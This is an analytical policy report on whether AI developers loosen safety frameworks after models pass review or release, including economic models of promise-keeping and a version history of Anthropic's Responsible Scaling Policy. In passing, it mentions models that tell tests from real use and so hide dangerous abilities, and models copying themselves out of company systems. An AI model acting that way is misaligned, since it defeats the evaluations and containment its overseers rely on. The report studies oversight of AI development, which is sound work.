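# Whether AI developers' safety commitments weaken after approval or release

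## What AI developers promise, and the gates their models pass

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish safety commitments, which are statements of what they will or will not do to limit the risks of their models. A company may promise to test a model for dangerous abilities, to hold it back until protections are ready, or to report the test results. Most commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of these practices into law, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report*.

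A gate is a point that a model or a company must pass before going on, such as an evaluation, an internal safety review, a release decision, or a regulator's approval. Passing often depends on a safety commitment. For example, a review board may clear a model because the company promises to monitor its users, or a government may hold off on regulation because an industry has pledged to test its products. The commitment still stands on paper after the model is through. This report is about whether developers later weaken its wording or do less to keep it.

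### Two rounds of collective promises

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first large set of joint commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments by AI companies. The companies promised to attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming) and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They would reward outsiders for reporting flaws, develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images, and publish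 a report on each significant new model. Finally, they would research societal risks and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies intended these promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so they have no fixed end date. But where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which in July 2023 meant GPT-4 and its rivals. A company whose new model only equalled the competition could argue that such commitments did not cover that model. For the September signatories, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own best model. Wang and colleagues, who later scored the signatories on their public record, found that the commitments included no mechanism for monitoring.

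The second round came at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen organisations agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA. Each promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in France early the next year, setting out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Each would also name the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. In the extreme, a signatory would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level. The signatories expected that their approaches might change, and promised to explain such changes publicly, with reasons. A company can therefore rewrite its framework without breaking its word, but only if it publicly explains what it changed and why.

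### The parts of a safety framework

To see how the parts fit together, suppose a developer called Tarn is training a model, Tarn-4, and worries that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

Tarn first sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches it if it can meaningfully help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Tarn also has to decide what to measure that help against. If it compares its model with whatever is available today, the threshold rises each time a rival releases something better. OpenAI avoids this in its 2025 framework by comparing against the tools available in 2021, and Tarn copies the idea.

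Tarn next sets up safeguards, which are measures that limit harm. It builds a filter that blocks answers about weapons, watches for accounts that keep trying to get them, and stores the model's weights where few employees can reach them. It also has to decide how well these safeguards must work before it releases the model. xAI's criterion for release is that a model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test.

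Tarn then adds a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. It will not release Tarn-4 without a working filter or train it further without secure storage for the weights. Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, contained such a commitment, and the company substantially rewrote the document in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

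Finally, Tarn includes a marginal-risk clause, which lets it relax its safeguards when competitors already pose a similar risk. If a rival has released an equally capable model with hardly any filter, Tarn may release its own with a weaker filter than planned. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has similar wording. When judging whether a release is acceptable, the company may consider whether similarly capable public models have few protections, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning has merit, because a strict filter on one model does little for society if an unfiltered equivalent is easily available. But it can also let the least careful company set the standard for the others.

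METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a group that evaluates AI models, covers the frameworks of twelve companies in its December 2025 edition. All twelve include safeguards on deployment, nine include capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting release, and eight have conditions for halting development. In the March 2025 edition, the last two counts were eight and seven, so written commitments to pause became slightly more common that year. The counts do not measure how strong the commitments are. They include both G42, a company in Abu Dhabi that must pause development if it cannot reach the necessary level of security, and NVIDIA, which has "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" and decides for itself when that is.

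### One model from training to update

Tarn-4 passes through roughly the same stages as a real model. During training, the company alone decides how large a run to start and whether to continue it. Developers usually promise at this stage to secure the weights and test checkpoints, which are saved intermediate versions of the model. Some frameworks, such as OpenAI's, go further. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches its High threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, safeguards are also required during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

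This last rule came into play in August 2026, when OpenAI judged that an unreleased model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had met the threshold. The halt was partial, since some Astra training met the new security requirements while much other work stayed paused. OpenAI also slowed down because of a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Even so, the company reached a threshold it had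 named in advance and stopped work to its own disadvantage, which is evidence of a promise kept.

The next stage is internal use. Tarn's engineers start writing code with Tarn-4 months before any customer sees it. Companies have tended to promise less at this stage, because they wrote many of their rules to address misuse by outsiders. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches a misuse threshold needs adequate deployment safeguards only for external release. A model that could greatly speed up AI research also needs them for "high-risk" internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage with its own alignment tests and close monitoring.

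Before release, evaluators test for the most dangerous things Tarn-4 can do. They usually use a version that seldom refuses and give it tools, because a determined attacker may get around the refusals. OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound on what the model might do in use. Testing has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. Most evaluators are the company's own staff. OpenAI promises outside evaluation of a model's dangerous capabilities only if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

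The results go to an internal safety review. At OpenAI, a committee of safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. Company leadership then makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and may accept any remaining risk. Cohere's chief executive delegates the decision to the chief scientist, and at Amazon senior leaders make it. In each case, the organisation that decides whether the model may pass also profits if it does. Governments can add their own gate at this point.

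At release Tarn publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Tarn then improves the model, connects it to new tools and lets customers retrain it, and each change could push the model over a threshold it had stayed below. Companies promise to test again after release, but the triggers vary widely. Microsoft promises a first-stage check at least every six months. Amazon promises a new evaluation before any major update that could meaningfully raise a model's capabilities. Google DeepMind requires a new full assessment only if it finds that the new version is materially more capable and that the gain could undermine the original case for the model's safety. The company makes both findings itself, so it decides whether an update gets a full assessment.

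### Four patterns of change

Suppose tests in March show that Tarn-4 is above the biology threshold, and the filter is months from ready. In April Tarn weakens its commitment before the gate, in order to pass it, by raising the threshold. In May it releases the model in full compliance with its framework.

Tarn could instead leave the text unchanged and interpret it narrowly at the gate. It might call a release to a million people a "preview" that the release rules do not cover, or call a much stronger model an update to the old one. Real frameworks leave room for this. Google DeepMind may skip its full assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, and someone has to judge what counts as a small number.

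When safety commitments weaken after a model passes its gate, the change is harder to notice and may not come from any single decision. Tarn releases the model with every safeguard in place. A year later, the monitoring team has lost half its staff, the filter lets more through because customers complained, and nobody has run the promised retest.

In the fourth pattern, a developer revises its commitments openly and gives its reasons. Tarn finds that its threshold catches harmless models, so it publishes a new one, explains what went wrong, and marks every change to the text. Anthropic keeps a dated public log of such revisions. The April 2026 entry records two small wording changes that the company made after readers pointed out unclear language.

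Dates, stated reasons, practice, and redlines (comparisons that mark each deleted and added word) help to tell these patterns apart.

| Pattern | Timing | Redline | Stated reasons | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening before a gate | Shortly before a model needs it | A looser rule, which the model now meets | None, or reasons that first appear along with the model | The model would have failed the old rule |
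| Narrow reading at the gate | At the release decision | No difference | An interpretation, often only after outsiders ask | The company skips a step that the plain wording requires |
| Decay after the gate | Months or years after release | Usually no difference | Usually none | Fewer tests, thinner monitoring, late reports |
| Open revision with reasons | Before the new rule takes effect, with no model waiting on it | Differences marked by the company itself | Specific enough for outsiders to check | Matches the new text from its first day |

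Dates are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the easiest to read too much into. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* lists four versions of the company's framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Large developers release models so often that almost any revision will fall close to some release. The timing therefore matters only if the model released around then would have failed the old version of the rule that changed.

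OpenAI's first framework let the company deploy only models whose risk scored "medium" or below after safeguards, a rule reproduced in the March 2025 edition of METR's comparison. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. OpenAI used to grade the risk that remained after safeguards, but it now grades the model's raw ability and then judges whether the safeguards suffice. A well-protected model could pass under either rule, but the newer one sets no fixed limit on the remaining risk. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the clearer risk categories and the new attention to threats such as models that copy themselves, while others were worried about the change.

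### Erosion and adaptation

That disagreement depends on the difference between erosion and adaptation, which applies to all four patterns. Erosion means that a company weakens what it promises or does without putting anything equivalent in its place. Adaptation means that it changes a commitment because evidence showed the old one was badly designed, whether or not the new one is looser. The policy of Magic, a coding-model company, allows for adaptation. If Magic's models score above 50% on a public programming benchmark, the company must put a full system of dangerous-capability tests in place before much further development. It may raise that threshold if public evidence emerges that models above it can spread freely without catastrophic risk, but only with board approval and advice from outside experts. Raising the threshold on those terms would loosen the commitment but would still be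 adaptation.

A company can weaken a safety commitment even when it announces the change openly, for example by saying that it is dropping an expensive safeguard to save money. To judge whether a revision weakens a commitment, readers can check whether evidence against the old rule existed before the company had a model that needed the change, and whether something else now serves the rule's purpose.

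Developers' practice is the hardest thing to observe, and their written commitments are a poor guide to it. Tarn could delete its promise of a monthly filter test and still run the test every month. Companies often do more than their frameworks require, and Google DeepMind notes that other considerations may lead it to adopt stricter safeguards than the ones it lists. Practice can also decline while the text stays the same, most easily where the wording was permissive from the start. xAI says it "may" shut down a system that threatens catastrophe, so leaving the system running would not breach its commitment.

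Outsiders mostly work from public documents, which can leave out what a company does in practice. Wang and colleagues gave eleven of sixteen companies zero for securing model weights because they found no adequate public evidence of it. A company with strong security that it kept quiet about would get the same score as one with weak security. Reviewers with access to internal records could settle more, depending on what they were asked to check. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to commission an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its own procedures. A reviewer could confirm that the filter test took place every month without checking whether the filter worked.

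## Why a promise is harder to keep once it has done its work

A developer gets most of the benefits of a safety commitment before most of the burdens. Suppose that Tarn, the imaginary developer from the last section, promises to let outside testers attack the filter on every new model for six weeks before release. The promise helps Tarn straight away. Its review board clears Tarn-4, a government puts off a bill it was drafting, and several researchers turn down other offers and join Tarn. When Tarn-5 is ready a year later, Tarn already has the approval, staff and goodwill, so for Tarn, keeping the promise now mostly means a six-week delay.

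The best policy to announce is often no longer the best one to carry out after other people have acted on it. Economists call this the time consistency problem. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004), a guide to the work of the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives the example of a government that promises lower taxes to firms that invest. Once the firms have invested, the government can collect more revenue by withdrawing the tax cut. This can happen even if the government meant its promise and its aims haven't changed.

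Kydland and Prescott considered long-run rules that are difficult to change. Such rules make it harder to go back on a promise, but also harder to respond to surprises. An AI developer that could never revise its safety framework could neither weaken nor adapt it.

### When a company keeps its promise

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if

*G* ≤ *pF* + *dV*

- *G* is the gain from breaking the promise, such as the revenue that a delay would have cost.
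- *p* is the chance that someone catches the company, from 0 to 1.
- *F* is the penalty if that happens.
- *V* is the value of being believed at the next gate. A trusted company might get a quicker review, or persuade a government not to regulate.
- *d* is the weight that the company puts on the future, from 0 to 1. It is close to 1 if the next gate is soon, and lower if the gate is years away or the company may not survive to reach it.

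The last term comes from Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They asked why a firm would keep a promise that no court enforces, such as one about the taste of a hamburger. They concluded that a firm keeps its word only if cheating would lose it more in future profits from repeat business than it gains now. If competition pushes prices down to cost, a firm has no future profits to lose, so it cheats. An AI developer with a comfortable lead therefore has more reason to protect its reputation than one whose rivals have competed its profits away.

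Suppose Tarn earns 20 billion dollars a year, or about 2.3 billion every six weeks. If delaying Tarn-5 would lose the company 5% of that six-week revenue, *G* is about 115 million dollars. The penalty is 1 million dollars, the most California can charge for one violation under SB 53, its law on safety frameworks. Even if Tarn is certain to be caught, the fine is less than 1% of what it gains by releasing early.

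The rest has to come from *V*. In this example, being believed is worth $150 million to Tarn at the next gate, and Tarn values a dollar a year from now at 70 cents. The figures are illustrative, and the table shows amounts in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Next gate | *p* | *F* | *pF* + *dV* | Does Tarn keep its promise (*G* = 115)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent gates | In 3 months | 0.5 | 1 | 137.7 | Yes |
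| Rare gates | In 2 years | 0.5 | 1 | 74.0 | No |
| Rare gates, certain detection | In 2 years | 1 | 1 | 74.5 | No |
| Rare gates, larger penalty | In 2 years | 0.5 | 100 | 123.5 | Yes |

Better detection hardly matters here, because doubling the chance of a tiny fine adds only half a million dollars. But the formula assumes that Tarn loses *V* whenever it breaks its promise, which fits a company that openly rewrites its framework. If Tarn skips the tests in secret, it loses *V* only if someone finds out, and the condition becomes *G* ≤ *p*(*F* + *dV*). With a gate every three months and a 50% chance of discovery, the right-hand side falls from 138 million to 69 million, and Tarn skips the tests. If the chance of discovery is 90%, the right-hand side is 124 million, and Tarn runs them. So detection matters most for hidden breaches by companies that have a reputation to lose.

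The most doubtful number is the 5%. Customers might wait six weeks and then buy, which would put *G* close to zero, or they might move to a rival and stay there for years. The revenue figure is more realistic but already dated. It is roughly the yearly rate reported for Anthropic in early 2026 in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. By the end of October, the company's rate had reached about 81 billion dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). With the other assumptions unchanged, *G* would now be about 467 million dollars, and the maximum fine would be the same.

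### What a reputation is worth

With penalties this small, almost everything depends on *V*, which nobody has measured well for AI developers. The closest evidence comes from the share prices of companies that regulators punish. Armour, Mayer and Polo studied British financial firms between 2001 and 2011, when regulators announced nothing until they had settled the penalty, so investors learned everything at once. In their VoxEU article *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, they report that the firms' market value fell on average by nine times the financial penalty. Share prices fell only when a firm had wronged its own customers or investors, and did not react when the victims were people who did not trade with the firm.

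American studies found much the same split. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) found that companies that had misstated their accounts lost more than 7.5 times as much from damage to their reputation as from legal penalties. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value about equal to their legal penalties, which leaves little room for any loss of reputation. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer data and got the same result. It also found that average penalties had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' value.

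This makes some safety commitments less secure. A filter against biological weapons mostly protects people who have never bought anything from Tarn, so investors may not care much if Tarn weakens it. But the studies do not cover all of *V*, because governments and outside evaluators also decide whether to believe a company at the next gate, and it is their job to care about harm to strangers.

### Rivals who do not wait

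*G* is large mainly because customers can go elsewhere during a delay. If every developer waited the same six weeks, Tarn would lose few customers. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave this kind of reason for dropping commitments that bound only his own company, saying that competitors were "blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing to go public, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly expects Anthropic to accept outside evaluators on its own, but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

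Competition does not always lead to a race, though. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of it, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Two evenly matched firms that start level with safety research do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing forever if

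*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

Here *λ* is the yearly risk of disaster from racing, averaged in a particular way, and *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's, so when both firms race, their profits grow at rate *α* − *β*. Suppose that rate is 10% a year and safety research moves at 60% of full speed. Racing then adds four percentage points to yearly growth, so it is worthwhile only if the risk of disaster is below about 4% a year.

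Two firms may fail to hold back even when both would gain from it. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing and restraint are both stable at intermediate levels of risk, because each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do. A public commitment could help by changing what rivals expect. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rivals respond. When the risk is low, firms race. The model therefore gives some hope for promises about catastrophes that would ruin the whole industry, but much less for promises about harms that a company would survive.

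Penalties can also help. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) describes a simulated race in which developers could choose whether to pledge to act safely. The pledges led to good outcomes when other developers or an institution punished those who broke them. Most real commitments have no arrangement for punishing developers who break them.

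### Investors and the 2024 prediction

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that responsible scaling policies, an early name for safety frameworks, "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". According to Gallagher, they argued that training a leading model costs so much that a developer depends on investors and suppliers of computing power, who would stop backing it if safety commitments got in the way of returns. Even a company that started out caring about safety would therefore have to behave like one that maximises profit. Hermle and Leicht also doubted that public pressure would help. Meta had no such policy at the time, and its business did not seem to have suffered.

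*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that many developers are startups running at enormous losses, and that struggling to survive makes them even less careful about rare disasters. In the formula, *d* is low for a company that may not exist at the next gate.

Anthropic no longer fits that description very well. Mowshowitz puts its cash at 131 billion dollars, and it had a positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. But EconoTimes reports that it has also committed to 900.9 billion dollars of purchases and leases, almost all for computing. About half of that falls due by the end of 2030, so the company has to keep growing quickly even if it is in no danger of going under this year.

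Investors also cannot just order a company to drop its safeguards. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, point out that OpenAI and Anthropic both raise billions from people who want a profit, yet let a few self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to give up for the good of humanity. They regard this as a deep conflict that may prove unmanageable. But the arrangement does give someone at each company the power to keep an expensive promise. Investors' main leverage is probably that the company will need more money later.

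Hermle and Leicht would have expected Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to rewrite its pause commitment, but not OpenAI's decision in August to halt some of its training. Their prediction was right about the direction of the pressure, though the word "easily" was too strong.

### Vague wording and small departures

Vague wording makes promises easier to break. If Tarn's framework calls for "adequate" testing, and a journalist discovers that the testers had two days, she has to argue that two days was inadequate. Gallagher reports that OpenAI defended one of its releases by calling the wording of its own framework "ambiguous". Outsiders often cannot even make such an argument, because published documents alone do not show whether a company did what it wrote, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes. Vague wording can also be an honest choice, since a company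 writing its first framework may not yet know which tests will work.

So far Tarn has been weighing costs and benefits, but organisations can also drift away from their rules without anyone deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but each time the shuttle came home safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. By then they had to prove that flying was unsafe, although the rule had once been that someone had to prove it was safe.

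*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI companies and describes four causes. Pressure to deliver makes safety work look like an obstacle, and a run of releases without disaster looks like proof that the safeguards are good enough. Worrying results stay within the team that found them, and outside overseers grow too close to the company to challenge it. At Tarn, the problem might start when the team skips a monthly filter test during a busy launch. Nothing bad happens, and the team skips it again in the summer. By the next year, a new employee reasonably concludes that the test is optional.

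The formula explains little here, because nobody at Tarn ever compared *G* with anything. A bigger fine may not help much if the staff sincerely believe they are following the rules. But there is only thin evidence that this kind of drift is happening at AI companies. Barkett and colleagues chose their historical cases from famous disasters, which can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They acknowledge that departures of safety researchers and revisions to frameworks are also consistent with companies learning as they go, and that AI developers are much more aware of these dangers than NASA was.

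### What pushes the other way

Employees are probably the strongest check on a hidden breach, because they know what the company did. Barkett and colleagues note that several people who left OpenAI between 2024 and 2026, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, publicly described their concerns. Such researchers are also hard to replace, so losing them hurts the company. But the company suffers that loss only once, and afterwards it has fewer people inside who will object.

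Customers help protect some safeguards more than others. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its accounts will care a lot about whether the agent leaks data or makes payments it should not. It has less reason to care about a biology filter. A pharmaceutical company might even want a weaker filter if the current one keeps blocking ordinary research.

Liability could make *F* far larger than any fine. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors its autonomous systems could expose it to liabilities that insurance may not cover. A company that expects lawsuits has a good reason to keep its safeguards, whatever its framework requires. But people usually sue over harm, so if Tarn skips six weeks of testing and nothing goes wrong, it may never be sued. If something goes catastrophically wrong, Tarn can lose no more than it owns, even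 if the damage is greater.

Finally, the people in charge may believe that the risks are real. The formula is based on Klein and Leffler's assumption that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. It leaves out the reason a chief executive has to wait if they think an untested model could kill thousands of people. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. That is weak evidence of belief, since lawyers list even remote dangers in such filings, and Mowshowitz thought that this one played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Costly decisions are better evidence. Belief in the risks can also make leaders less likely to keep a promise. If they think their company is the most careful one, they may conclude that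 the world is safer if it stays ahead, and that a delay would be irresponsible.

### Testing the explanation

If the formula is roughly right, promises that are easy to keep should outlast harder ones. Companies would probably keep publishing system cards while loosening their promises to delay a release. Testing and monitoring that outsiders cannot see would probably weaken before the published commitments do. A promise made to win a single approval should weaken faster than one that the same regulator checks every few months.

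Barkett and colleagues also suggest checking whether revisions follow new information about safety, which would suggest that companies are learning, or competitive events, which would suggest that they are drifting. A company that calculates its own interests would also respond to competitors, so this test cannot separate calculation from drift, but it can help to separate both from learning. As with release dates, a single coincidence proves little, so the test needs many revisions. It would also miss pressure that never shows up in the text. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, described one example, the pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities.

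A company would count against the formula if it kept an expensive promise with nobody watching, or if it strengthened its safeguards after passing the last gate it expected to face. OpenAI's halt in August is a less clear case. It was costly, but the company announced it publicly and could expect some credit for it. A large enough *V* would explain the halt, as it would any kept promise, and nobody can observe *V* directly. A fairer test is to compare a cheap promise with an expensive one that the same company made to the same audience at about the same time, since *V* and *d* should be similar for both. If the company keeps the expensive promise as reliably as the cheap one, then cost does not decide whether its promises last.

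## How Anthropic's promise to pause changed, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI. The policy has gone through nine versions, so readers can follow a single promise from one to the next. Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, as worded in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). If the safeguards were late, Anthropic would have to pause.

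| Version | In force from | Main change | Closest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | A pause if safeguards are late, except in an extreme emergency | Starting point |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | A wider exception for careless rivals, and less frequent testing | Weakening before a gate (the exception); open revision (the rest) |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds, but no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Open revision |
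| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard excludes employees who can reach the weights | Weakening before a gate |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No pause commitment, and new reports and goals | Open revision (the pause); weakening before a gate (the AI research threshold) |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold | Open revision |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More outside control over reviews | Open revision |
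| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Open revision, with a very short reason |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold, and fewer staff see full reports | Open revision, close to a gate |

Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026. The company has published redlines showing the changes in small revisions such as 2.2 and 3.1, but its log has none for the two big rewrites, 2.0 and 3.0. For those, readers have to compare the texts themselves or rely on the company's summary.

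### The exception widens

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was enough for its models in 2023, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what models several generations away would need.

Version 1.0 had a narrow exception to the pause, which a rival's slightly worse filter would not have triggered. GovAI quotes the exception as covering an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was moving so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it.

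A footnote in version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. This marginal-risk clause made the promise to pause depend on what competitors did. The changelog reproduced in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes eleven notable changes in version 2.0, but not the wider exception. All of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2, so none needed the exception at the time. But the company had loosened the rule without publicly saying why, which is closest to weakening before a gate.

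Anthropic was much more open about the rest of version 2.0. It had promised a full round of tests after every three months of improvements to a trained model, and it extended this to six months. It said the old schedule had pushed its teams to test often when they should have been working on better tests. It also dropped a requirement that tests leave a sixfold safety margin, measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Nobody could yet estimate such a margin with confidence. Some rules became stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and it now had to make an affirmative case that a model was well short of each threshold.

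Anthropic also admitted to four lapses in the policy's first year. It finished its latest tests three days late. It replaced a test of autonomy without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required an update. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. In these small ways, practice slipped while the text stayed the same, and outsiders know about the lapses because the company reported them. Anthropic responded to three of the four by changing the policy. Those changes may have been right, since the reason for testing less often was plausible, but a three-day delay is weak evidence for doubling the interval between tests.

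*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside comparison of the two versions, describes another difference. The first policy covered containment, which includes stopping a model from copying itself out of the company's systems, while the second covered only security against theft.

### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, saying that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Less than two months later, it began using ASL-3 safeguards without having written the ASL-4 standard. But version 2.1 also added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes and split the AI research threshold in two, so Anthropic had at least described some of the dangers above ASL-3.

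Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The only substantive change from version 2.1 was to narrow the set of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. It now excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as people who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic still had to guard against employees without such access.

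Anthropic argued that the danger at this level was that large numbers of people might use an unguarded model to make weapons, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filter than from theft. Only a few employees could steal the weights, so in its view they added little to the risk. The argument is sensible for amateurs and biological weapons, but a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model.

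The timing is harder to defend. The argument for the change does not depend on anything specific to May 2025, so Anthropic could have made it when it wrote the standard in 2024. Instead, Anthropic changed the standard eight days before first having to meet it. Knowing whether its security would have failed the old wording would settle the matter, but outsiders cannot tell. On the public evidence, this is the clearest case in the policy's history of Anthropic weakening a requirement just before it applied, although the change was small.

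### What a pause would have involved

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic set out what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. First, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve a temporary measure that gave the same level of assurance. For example, they could block all answers on a subject or keep the model's weights on an isolated network.

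If no temporary measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one. If it could not secure the model's weights, it would delete them. It would also monitor any newer model in training, and pause training once that model was as capable as the one that needed protection. It could resume training when the security standard was in place, even if the filters for users were not. Anthropic expected to need the harshest steps only rarely, and promised to prepare its staff for a possible pause.

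These instructions covered only ASL-3. Anthropic reports that it introduced those safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost, and that the policy had pushed it to build better filters. So it kept the detailed part of its promise, though the change to the security standard made this a little easier. After that, the promise to pause mattered mainly for ASL-4. Anthropic had said only that it would describe the ASL-4 safeguards before training or releasing a model that needed them.

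### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its general promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also dropped its unilateral promise to protect its model weights against theft by states. It now recommends that the whole industry reach roughly that standard, which the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4.

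The company also dropped a requirement for an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. Version 2.2 required this once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one, at which AI would produce two years of progress in one year.

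On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Under version 2.2 of its policy, the company had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show otherwise. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later. This timing fits weakening before a gate better than open revision. In Anthropic's favour, before it rewrote the policy it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered much of what the affirmative case was for, and had promised similar reports for later models.

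GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards, which is mostly right. The company still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones, against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. But the promise no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic removed from the threshold without explanation. GovAI suggests that the company may now think these weapons are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. GovAI worked from public documents, so it could assess what Anthropic promises but not how well the filters work.

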